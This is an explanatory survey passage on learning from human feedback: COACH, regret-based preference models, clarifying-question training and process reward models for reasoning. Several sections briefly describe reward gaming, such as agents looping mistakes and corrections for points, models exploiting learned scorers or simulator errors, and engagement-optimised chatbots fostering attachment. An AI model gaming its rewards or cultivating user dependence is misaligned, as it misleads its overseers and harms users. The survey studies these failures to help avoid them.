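MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for trainers who score in this way. COACH uses each score to change the policy directly. Let θ stand for the policy's adjustable numbers and π(s, a) for the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. A score f then changes θ by

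Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a).

Here α sets the size of the change, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction to move θ to make the action more likely. Praise moves the policy in that direction, punishment moves it the opposite way, and a score of zero leaves it unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for common actions being scored more often.

The rule comes from a standard result, the policy gradient theorem. The expected return rises fastest when θ moves in the direction of the sum of ∇π(s, a) · Q(s, a) over all states and actions, with each state weighted by how often the agent visits it. An agent that collects scores as it acts samples from that sum, so scores equal to Q move the policy in the right direction on average. The trainer can also subtract V(s) from each score, which leaves the advantage. The average update stays the same because the action probabilities in a state always add up to 1,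 so their changes cancel when the same number is subtracted from every action's score. With such scores, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves.

An action's advantage shrinks as the agent improves. If the agent in the data job runs the diagnostic test with probability p, its average return is 3 + 5p and the test's advantage is 8 − (3 + 5p) = 5(1 − p). This advantage is 4 when p = 0.2, 0.5 when p = 0.9, and 0 when p = 1. Human trainers also give less feedback as an agent learns, although MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue could be the reason.

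Under COACH, fading praise does no harm, because even a small positive score makes the action more likely. But fading praise can mislead an agent that remembers scores and takes the action with the highest one. Suppose the agent could also restart the machine, which has an action value of 5, and the overseer scored restarting at +1 when the agent's average return was 4. Once the agent runs the test nine times in ten, the overseer scores the test at only +0.5. If the agent compares this with the old +1, it restarts the machine and gets 5 instead of 8.

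MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of unlearning in a real robot. Using TAMER, they gave the robot many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, and they also taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this once, and the robot then moved forward, because the weak reward had pulled the predicted score for staying below the score for moving.

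In a broader comparison, COACH learned all five behaviours that MacGlashan and colleagues tried to teach the robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three simplest. The version of COACH on the robot could also apply a strong reward to a long series of earlier actions. This helped when the trainer lured the robot to the cylinder with the ball and then rewarded the whole approach. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how COACH worked, so we can infer little about ordinary users from the comparison.

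In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) tested mismatches between scores and training rules in a simulated grid. They generated three kinds of exact scores: rewards, advantages, and a 1 or 0 for whether the action matched the trainer's intended policy. TAMER did poorly with rewards and had difficulty with advantages. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the sum of later scores, did well with all three, although Shah and colleagues could not prove that it always would with advantages.

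They also found that COACH ignores the task's discount factor when it passes scores back to earlier actions, so it can pursue a distant reward when discounting makes a nearer one worth more. Their variant, E-COACH, weights later scores by the discount factor, and they prove that it converges for all three kinds of score. For the scores of 1 and 0, the proof assumes that the run never ends. In a task that ends at the goal, an agent that adds up such scores could still get a higher total by alternating right and wrong moves than by finishing.

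### Scores as messages

A person who tells an agent "good" may only mean that the last step was right. Shah and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ho and colleagues, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, as evidence that trainers do not typically give one-step rewards. On the view stated in its title, a trainer who praises the same step three times is repeating a message and does not intend to reward the agent three times. Loops arise when training treats the message as a reward, because the agent can then get more reward by prompting the same praise again.

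This may be why people who teach each other well can be poor at teaching learning algorithms. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) notes that people can teach each other simple concepts by example almost optimally, but cites an experiment in which people failed to teach simple reinforcement learners to follow a trail across a nine-cell grid.

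Trainers also follow different conventions when they give feedback. Zhang and colleagues describe research by Loftin and others in which some trainers rewarded correct actions and ignored mistakes, others mainly punished mistakes, and some were largely inactive. Silence can therefore mean approval from one trainer and disapproval from another. Cederborg and colleagues found that they could change what silence meant by changing the instructions. A designer can also shape what feedback means by telling overseers whether to rate the immediate result or the action's usefulness for the whole task, and whether to compare the action with the agent's usual behaviour or with the best available action.

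### Judging part of a run

Many training methods ask people to compare two short clips of behaviour instead of scoring single actions. Christiano and colleagues (2017) used clips lasting one or two seconds. In the usual model of these comparisons, people prefer the clip with the larger total reward within it, so nothing that happens after the clip affects their choice.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond to regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. If chance plays no part in what follows an action, the regret of a clip is

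V∗(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V∗(end)],

where V∗ is the best return available from a state. Suppose an agent gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it going from six steps away to four, and another shows it going from six steps away to eight. Both clips have summed rewards of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split between them. The regrets are −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0 and −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4, and on the scale Knox and colleagues use, a difference of 4 means that about 98% of choices favour the first clip.

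Comparing clips by regret can also favour a short-term sacrifice. In another of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall and ends before the crash, while a second shows a car scraping along the wall to avoid crashing. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because it leaves out the crash, while the second includes the penalty for scraping. The second has the lower regret, and Knox and colleagues expect most readers to prefer it. When chance plays a part, regret under their full definition depends on the decision rather than on luck, so buying a lottery ticket remains a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins.

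Knox and colleagues then collected human preferences in a grid-world task. Regret predicted these preferences better than summed rewards did, and training based on regret produced policies that served people's interests better. So people often consider later consequences without being asked, and the bias against actions with delayed benefits is not universal. But the regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is far easier in a grid world than in a large software project. Knox and colleagues expect this assumption to be less true where people have less expertise.

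*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if preferences already include the future, a system that treats them as summed rewards instead learns an approximation of the advantage over an optimal policy. With exact advantages the mistake would be harmless, because the best action in every state scores 0 and no loop can total more than that. But a learned model is never exact, and if each action in a loop scores 0.1 instead of 0, an agent that adds up undiscounted scores can again gain by never finishing. Knox and colleagues recommend taking the action with the highest learned advantage instead. They suggest that interpreting the scores as advantages also better explains chatbot training, which in effect sets the discount factor to 0.

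When people compare clips, they can only account for the future they expect. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models a preference as a comparison of the rewards in each clip plus the value the person believes its final state has. Two people with the same goal can then disagree because they expect different things to happen next. For example, annotators might rank the diagnostic test above or below a guess depending on whether they expect the agent to use the test's output.

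*SP3O* (2026) takes a position between summed rewards and regret, arguing that a person watching a clip can understand the agent's behaviour and extrapolate what it will do next. This is more plausible than assuming that annotators know the optimal policy, but *SP3O* supports it only by argument, without data on what annotators attend to. If this view is right, the length and choice of clips affect the scores, because a clip that stops before the agent uses what it learned gives the viewer little to extrapolate from.

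Designers may also be able to change how people judge, which *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explores. Its analysis of regret suggests comparing clips that start from the same state. The starting value then cancels out, so annotators need only weigh the rewards in each clip and the prospects at its end, without having to separate good behaviour from a lucky starting position.

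## Clarifying questions and other moves that pay off later in a conversation

In chatbot training, an annotator usually judges a single reply, before the user has responded to it. This puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage, because the annotator can see that a question delays the answer but can't see the better answer it leads to, which hasn't been written yet.

### What a question is worth

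Suppose a user asks an assistant to translate a long contract into Portuguese without saying whether it is for Brazil or Portugal. Half of the users who ask this want the Brazilian version and half want the European one. The right version is worth 1 to the user and the wrong one is worth 0. Asking a question takes up the user's time, which subtracts 0.1.

| First reply | Value visible in that reply | Value of the whole conversation |
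|---|---|---|
| Translate for Brazil | 0.5 on average | 0.5 |
| Ask which country | −0.1 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |

Looking ahead doesn't always help the annotator. An annotator who assumes Brazil values the translation at 1 and the question at 0.9, and so prefers the translation. If 60% of annotators assume Brazil, a majority vote favours translating at once, which is worth only 0.6.

The 0.9 also assumes that the assistant uses the reply well. If it gets the translation right with probability u after asking, the question is worth u − 0.1, which exceeds 0.5 only when u is above 0.6. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, found that training quickly taught models when to ask, but their final answers were much less accurate than their decisions to ask.

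Sometimes answering first is better. If having to correct a wrong translation lowers its value by k, translating at once is worth 1 − k/2, so asking first is better only if k is above 0.2. People seem to reason this way when mistakes are easy to fix. In a block-building task that *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examines, human builders given an ambiguous instruction tended to guess rather than ask. Designers should therefore not reward questions for their own sake.

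### Labels that include the next exchange

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that single-turn labels are why models tend to pick one reading of an ambiguous request and answer it. They tested whether labels that account for the next exchange produce better questions, but did not test their suspicion on human annotators.

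In their method, a model first proposes six clarifying questions about a factual query. For each answer that a user might expect, a simulated user replies to each question, and a second model then answers the query. The method prefers the question that leads the most users to the answer they expected. The baseline ranked the same candidate questions with a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn comparisons. The F1 scores below measure the overlap between the answers users got and the ones they expected on 1,960 test queries.

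| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks, before preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asks, single-turn preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Asks, preferences after the next exchange | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Judging responses by later turns added between 4.4 and 5.6 points. Both kinds of preference training produced models that always ask, so this gain comes from asking better questions, not from knowing when to ask. Zhang and colleagues also trained models that could choose whether to ask. The Llama 2 version asked a question on about 56% of queries and scored 24.3, while asking equally often but at random scored 23.4, so it had learned only a little about when a question is worthwhile.

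The simulated users may also have been too helpful, because they saw the expected answer when writing their replies. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still hint at it, and real users who ask a factual question don't know the answer. Such hints may explain why Llama 2's gain over answering at once was as large on unambiguous queries (from 25.4 to 38.3) as on ambiguous ones (from 16.8 to 28.2). Zhang and colleagues instead take this as a sign that questions help even when the query is clear.

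### Looking several turns ahead

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations about writing, programming and mathematics. They score a reply by simulating what might follow it and averaging the scores of the resulting conversations:

score(reply) = E[R∗(conversation so far + reply + simulated continuation)].

R∗ is task success plus a judge model's rating of the interaction, minus a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write. The score is therefore an estimated action value, with a simulated user writing part of the conversation that follows. The simulation usually stopped after two further turns to save computation.

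In one of their examples, a user wants code that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied code immediately, but it also removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other reply asked about the user's preferences. A judge of helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero on a test of the task itself, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. Only the scores that accounted for later turns strongly favoured the question.

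Wu and colleagues compared their trained model with the original Llama 3.1 and with the original given a prompt that encouraged questions. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user.

| Task | Original | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: similarity to a target article (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming: share of tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: share correct | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

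They report an average improvement of 18.5% over the prompted model, or 1.8 to 4 points on these low scores. The judge's rating of interactivity rose much more, from 62 to 92 in the writing task, but training had rewarded interactivity directly. The most relevant comparison changed only how many future turns the reward counted. In the writing task, counting one to three future turns worked better than scoring only the immediate reply.

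Wu and colleagues also had 201 people each write a document with one of the three assistants. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time users spent by 10.4%. Users also spent 15.6% less time with it than with the prompted version, which often asked unnecessary questions.

### Preferences between whole conversations

The annotator can also wait until the conversation ends before judging it. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues argue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) that an annotator cannot tell whether a question was better than an answer without seeing how the user reacts and what the chatbot does next. Their other example is a seller whose high opening price looks like a mistake until the sale goes through.

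Researchers trained a model to teach a simulated student, and the teacher had to find out whether the student preferred discussion, lectures or hands-on work. Google's Gemini Ultra provided the training feedback by comparing pairs of complete lessons. In the baseline, a model instead compared two possible replies at one point in the lesson, with instructions to consider their effect on the rest. Ordinary RLHF on complete lessons beat RLHF on single replies in 54.8% of 1,000 comparisons for a model with 770 million parameters, and in 82.0% for one with 3 billion. A new algorithm, which trains the teacher to give lessons that the judge prefers to its own earlier ones, beat the same baseline in 72.3% and 95.1%. Gemini Ultra also judged these comparisons and no people rated the lessons, so the results measure agreement with Gemini's preferences.

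In another baseline, the labelling model saw each possible reply played out to the end of the lesson. The teacher trained on these labels did no better than the one trained on labels for single replies, winning 48.5% of comparisons against it. Shani and colleagues suggest that labels based on played-out lessons become biased as the teacher changes, because they reflect how the old teacher would have continued. An overseer makes the same error when rating refactoring on the assumption that the work that follows will be clumsy.

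### Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one assistant that differed only in the simulated users they practised with. One copy practised with a language model given written instructions to play the user, and its score with that simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5. But when 283 people compared assistants side by side on writing tasks, they preferred this copy to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%). Another copy practised with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages, and people preferred it to the untrained assistant 58.1% of the time.

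This is hard to reconcile with the satisfied users of CollabLLM, which was also trained with a role-playing model. The two projects used different assistants, rewards and ways of asking people, and either result could depend on these differences. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, using a larger fine-tuned simulator helped, but using a larger role-playing model didn't.

Models that role-play users are especially misleading about clarifying questions because they cooperate so readily. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators so cooperative that agents succeeded more often with them than with humans. In the user study for *ProCompNav* (2026), a navigation system that asks which object the user means, 89.1% of people's replies to open questions had at most three words, while simulated users replied at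 length. People may not reply at all. In a health chatbot test described in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), only one of ten participants directly answered the chatbot's clarifying questions. Participants said they did not always notice the questions or think they had to answer them to get a relevant reply.

Such users would reverse the result of the translation example. If one user in ten answers the question and the assistant guesses for the other nine, asking is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.45, less than the 0.5 for translating at once. At least a fifth of users have to answer for asking to do at least as well as translating at once.

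*SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes more optimistically that simulators can be an effective, cheap substitute for people when developers evaluate assistants. Training demands more of a simulator than evaluation does, because the assistant can learn to exploit the simulator's errors. Suh and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the assistant that had practised with a role-playing model scored 88.5 with that model but 72.9 with the fine-tuned simulator.

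### Too many questions and too few

CollabLLM also learned to ask needless questions. When Wu and colleagues tested the programming-trained version on a different set of questions, it asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16.3% for the original model. On clear ones, the rate rose from 9.6% to 27.7%. With the values from the translation example, asking a question gains 0.4 on an ambiguous request and loses 0.1 on a clear one, so this change would help overall if more than about 11% of requests were ambiguous. That threshold would be higher if users found questions more annoying. Some of CollabLLM's users complained that it asked them to repeat information they had already given.

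*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which a conversation scores 1 if the assistant identifies what a simulated user means, minus penalties for useless questions and for the length of the assistant's messages. K2-Think V2 identified the meaning in 74.5% of conversations but scored −4.24, because it asked roughly four questions per conversation and wrote at great length. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 79.3% of conversations with roughly 1.2 questions each and scored 0.66. When the simulated users were vague, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked almost twice as many questions but succeeded less often.

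Other systems stop asking too early. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) tested a model that had to recover missing details from a simulated user. With a fixed number of questions, training raised the share it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%, but when the trained model could decide when to stop, it asked too few questions. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), the multi-turn reinforcement learning method ArCHer asked the right number of questions in only 34.2% of the cases that needed three, compared with 66.7% for a model trained to imitate good examples. ArCHer usually stopped one question short. Training over a longer horizon can account for a question's later benefit, but the agent still has to learn when another question is worth asking.

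Designers can also score the questions themselves. *When and What to Ask* (2026) sets a reward of −2.0 for answering too early, −0.8 for a question that misses every gap in the request, 0.8 for one that addresses some of the gaps and 1.0 for one that addresses them all. A step-by-step score can favour asking a question, provided somebody has listed the missing information beforehand. But these rewards suit an agent that picks its best next reply. If training added them up over a conversation, asking about two gaps separately could earn 1.6, compared with 1.0 for asking about both at once.

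*Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a small model for software tasks to ask for information that affects success and that users can provide. The model matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions, although the test covered only one round of questions. Methods like these have not yet changed ordinary chatbots much, and *Let Me Clarify* (2026) still describes clarifying behaviour as rare in practice.

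### When satisfied users are the wrong measure

Having users rate the whole conversation avoids the annotator's bias against questions, but users can be biased in favour of questions. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people recommendations for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of every three recommendations broke a requirement shown on the participant's screen, such as a deadline.

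Participants who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendation, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81 in the other group. They accepted 52% of faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39%, and 76% of sound ones, compared with 61%. They overlooked faults more often in the parts of the decision the assistant had asked about than in other parts. Zheng and colleagues can't separate the effect of being asked from that of getting a personalised answer. Either way, training on satisfaction or acceptance would reward questions partly for making users less careful.

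Rewarding a chatbot for keeping people talking carries a more serious risk. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a value model for a mental-health chatbot that predicts users' further messages and whether they will return within a given number of days. These predictions extend well beyond the next reply, but people may return because the chatbot helps them or because they have come to depend on it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. This is a correlation, and *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues, without measuring it, that attachment is a predictable result of optimizing for engagement. Still, rewarding longer conversations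 could encourage a chatbot to send such messages. A safer conversation-level score checks whether the user's task succeeded and deducts points for every extra turn.

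## Detours and corrections in reasoning and agent tasks

A language model that reasons before it answers may write hundreds of steps, some of them detours. It may try a method that fails, detect the failure and switch to another. An overseer who scores each step for correctness gives the failed attempt a low score, even if it helped the model find the solution.

Suppose a model must find the whole number whose cube is 2,197 and currently has a 50% chance of success. The table gives invented chances of success after each of three possible next steps.

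| Next step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question in other words | Yes | 50% |
| Propose 12 and check it | No | 90% |
| Propose 12 and stop there | No | 0% |

Repeating the question is correct but doesn't help the model find the answer. Proposing 12 is wrong, but it helps if the model checks it, because 12³ is 1,728 and the answer must therefore be slightly larger. The model can then try 13, which is right.

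### Two ways to label a step

Process reward models learn from labels made by either people or a program. Human annotators read a solution and mark its steps as right or wrong. A program has a language model finish the solution several times from a given step. The fraction of attempts that reach the known answer estimates the step's action value, assuming a reward of 1 for a right answer and that the same model continues the solution.

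Many programs convert the share of successful attempts into a yes-or-no label. Under one common rule, a step counts as correct if any of eight attempts succeeds. If the finishing model repairs a certain mistake 20% of the time, at least one of eight attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%, so the program usually labels the mistake as correct. On a very hard problem, a correct step may lead to the answer only 5% of the time. The program would then label that step as wrong with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%, because all eight attempts would fail that often.

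Finishing a solution eight times from every step takes a lot of compute. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a binary search that reduces this work by repeatedly halving the part of the solution where the first wrong step could be. The search works only if a solution that has gone wrong stays wrong, which isn't true when a model corrects itself.

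### Early evidence for scoring steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school word problems. Some versions of the model learned from complete solutions written by people, and others only from whether the final answer was right. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one.

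| Training and selection | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers, majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions, majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers, reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions, reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Supervising the steps made little difference to the final answers but greatly affected the reasoning. In one solution that reached the right answer, the model multiplied by two because there are "2 days in a day". The figures for flawed reasoning are rough, since they come from 200 problems per model and raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if a solution counted as flawed only when both raters found an error, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

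Uesato and colleagues also tried something close to step-by-step approval. The model proposed 96 candidates for each step, kept the one that the step scorer rated highest, and then trained on the resulting solutions. It got 12.9% of final answers wrong, compared with 12.7% for a model trained on whole solutions picked by an outcome scorer. The gap was wider when each model gave a single answer without any selection, at 34.4% against 31.2%. In early experiments, selecting step by step at test time also raised the error rate by 1 to 2 percentage points compared with selecting whole solutions. Judging one step at a time therefore gave slightly worse results even on short arithmetic problems.

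These problems allowed few useful detours. The annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, which could be a false statement or a step that the model would have to undo. That step and every later one counted as incorrect, however well the model recovered.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clearer advantage for step scores on harder mathematics. They collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. A model built on GPT-4 then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and a reward model picked one solution per problem. The process reward model picked a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained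 on identical solutions, using their large process reward model in place of human annotators. Step labels again gave better results. They also did better on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 72.9% correct compared with 63.8% for outcome labels.

Lightman and colleagues explain this by credit assignment, which means working out which steps caused a success or failure. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning that an attempt failed provides little information, whereas a step label shows where the error is.

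The experiment doesn't show how training on step scores affects a model, because Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to choose between finished solutions. They scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct, which would also penalize detours. Suppose a 20-step solution contains one mistake that the model later repairs, with a probability of 0.1 for that step and 0.98 for each of the others. Its score is 0.98¹⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.07. A 20-step solution with a probability of 0.9 at every step scores 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and ranks higher.

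Lightman and colleagues also ran into the opposite problem, steps that are correct but useless. Their annotators labeled a correct step positive only if it made progress, and neutral otherwise. Early in the project, the annotators rated several candidates for each step, and the solution continued from a positive candidate, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Many solutions got stuck in endless neutral steps that sounded reasonable but hardly advanced. Lightman and colleagues then switched to complete solutions and had annotators stop at the first wrong step. This saved effort, but any later step that corrected the mistake went unlabeled.

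### Scoring the progress a step makes

In *Rewarding Progress*, researchers at Google and Carnegie Mellon University argue that a model may need repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover an answer. They therefore score a step by how much it changes the chance of success:

Aμ(s, a) = Qμ(s, a) − Vμ(s).

This is the step's advantage under μ, the separate prover policy, which tries to finish the solution from before and after the step. Repeating the question scores 0. Proposing 12 and checking it scores +0.4 if the prover's chances match those in the example. A wrong turn that lowers the prover's chance of success from 50% to 30% scores −0.2, and a correction that then raises it from 30% to 60% scores +0.3.

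The researchers combine this progress score with the policy's own chance of success:

score(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) + α · Aμ(s, a),

where π is the policy in training and α sets the weight of progress. Measuring progress under π itself would add nothing, because ordinary training on outcomes already uses π's advantages.

The prover should be neither too weak nor too strong. One kind of prover makes K attempts and succeeds if any of them is right, so its chance of success is 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ, where q is the chance that a single attempt is right. For example, q might be 5% after a useless step and 15% after a helpful one.

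| Attempts | Success after the useless step | Success after the helpful step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 15.0% | 10.0 points |
| 4 | 18.5% | 47.8% | 29.3 points |
| 32 | 80.6% | 99.4% | 18.8 points |
| 128 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.1 points |

In the researchers' search experiments with their smallest model, a prover with four attempts worked better than one with two or 32. When they rewarded steps by a strong prover's action values instead of by progress, the model learned only to rephrase the question. Rephrasing scored well because the strong prover could still solve the problem from there.

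Earlier automatic step scores in reinforcement learning had improved accuracy by only 1 to 2% over outcome rewards. Progress scores improved it by more than 6%, and the model needed about a fifth to a sixth as many training samples to match its accuracy with outcome rewards. Search guided by these scores was more than 8% more accurate than using an outcome reward model to pick a complete solution. The best prover (the model used to score progress) in training had 2 billion parameters, even when the policy had 9 billion, so the scorer does not necessarily need to be stronger than the agent.

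Outcome rewards lower the probability of every step in a failed solution, but progress scores can still reward its good steps. Step scores can therefore preserve useful detours as well as suppress them. The experiments covered only math problems with known answers, where a program can measure progress by finishing the solution many times.

### When value labels stand in for correctness

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared process reward models trained on automatic labels, on labels from a language model acting as judge, and on Lightman and colleagues' human labels. They tested each model on finding the first error in a solution and on picking one of eight solutions. The error-finding score combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors.

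| Source of labels | Training examples | Error-finding score | Right answers after picking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The order reverses between the last two columns. Zhang and colleagues explain that automatic labels estimate future success, while a process reward model is supposed to judge whether the current step is right. They regard the difference as noise. But a designer who wants to keep useful detours needs to measure future success. The automatic labels were only slightly better at this here, and none of the three models picked answers as well as a majority vote, which scored 66.2%.

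Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the automatic labels and the judge agreed on where the error was. This removed about 60% of the data, and the resulting model found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. However, the filter also discards solutions in which the judge marked a mistake but the finishing model could still recover. Those cases would teach a scorer to distinguish a wrong step from one that rules out a correct answer.

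Correctness labels are better for catching right answers that rest on wrong reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tested process reward models on such solutions and found that every openly available model caught fewer than half of the errors on average. Their own two models, trained on the filtered data, caught 54% and 58%. Four of the older models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests they were mainly grading the answer.

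Combining process and outcome rewards in training may also help. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) compares a method that does this with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The share of right answers with flawed reasoning fell from 8% to 6%, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Scoring steps after a mistake

If annotators stop at the first mistake, a process reward model is never trained on a successful correction. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on three existing models. All the test solutions reached the right answer, some without error and some after the solver corrected an error. The table shows how often each model classified these solutions as correct.

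| Process reward model | Solutions without errors | Solutions with a corrected error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd | 79% | 27% |

This is direct evidence that step scorers can undervalue self-correction, but its size varies greatly from one scorer to another.

Yang and colleagues wrote two labelling rules to fix the problem. A step that builds on an earlier mistake counts as incorrect, but a step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach counts as correct. A language model applied the rules to 1.7 million examples. A process reward model trained on these labels picked the right answer from 64 solutions for 81.6% of problems in a standard test set, compared with 77.8% for the best existing model. With about a million labels on the same solutions, the new rules also outperformed automatic labels, 78.6% to 76.0%.

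The automatic labels depended heavily on which model finished the solutions. When Yang and colleagues used two different models, the labels agreed on only 79% of steps, and agreement was lower for longer solutions.

The new rules still give the mistaken step a low label. This did no harm in Yang and colleagues' main test, which scored each solution by its last step, so a corrected mistake did not lower the score. But an agent that picks every step by its score would avoid the mistaken step and never reach the correction.

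Designers disagree about how to label such an attempt. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to relabel a step as incorrect if later reasoning had to repair it. *VersaPRM* (2025) is more lenient and counts a logical approach as good even if it turns out to lead the wrong way. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) proposes judging only the reasoning that the model has not retracted. This last approach suits checking finished work, where an abandoned mistake does not affect the conclusion. For training, VersaPRM's lenient label is safer if the designer wants the model to keep trying uncertain approaches.

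Rewarding corrections can create the same kind of loop as too much praise. If a mistake scores 0 and its correction scores 1, an agent's total rises by a point each time it makes a mistake and fixes it. The gain disappears if the mistake scores −1, or if the designer uses progress scores. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) instead rewards the quality of a correction. The model has to judge the earlier step truthfully, locate any error precisely and propose a valid next step, so it can't earn the reward by inventing errors in correct work.

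### Self-correction without step scores

The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided process reward models, which score each reasoning step, when it trained its reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since models may label steps badly and people cannot label enough of them. Finally, the model being trained learns to exploit the learned scorer, and retraining the scorer takes more resources and complicates training. *VeriGate* (2026) raises the same concern about models exploiting errors in learned step scores.

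DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training. It published no measurements of its attempts and cautions that its failures don't prove the approach unworkable.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a first version of R1, with rewards based on automatic checks of the final answer and its format. Its accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, the model began to write longer solutions, recheck its work and try alternative approaches, although none of these behaviours was rewarded directly. Outcome rewards allow this because they credit every step of a solution that ends well, including failed attempts, though also idle remarks and lucky errors.

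It is less clear how much the rechecking contributed. *First Try Matters* (2025) finds that the steps after a model's first candidate answer mostly confirm that answer, and that training on more of these steps helps mainly by making the first answer more accurate. *FoE* (2026) similarly finds that later solutions tend to be worse than the first, and that models often leave an error uncorrected or only appear to correct it.

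A scorer that discourages a model from rechecking a complete answer may therefore reduce accuracy very little. But these findings are weaker evidence about detours before the first answer. If a model tries 12, rejects it as too small and then answers 13, *First Try Matters* would probably count all of this as the first try.

### Agents that use tools

Detours are harder to judge when an agent uses a browser, edits code or calls other software. An agent can't undo an action such as sending an email the way a model can abandon a wrong line of algebra. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, unlike in mathematics, so scorers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome.

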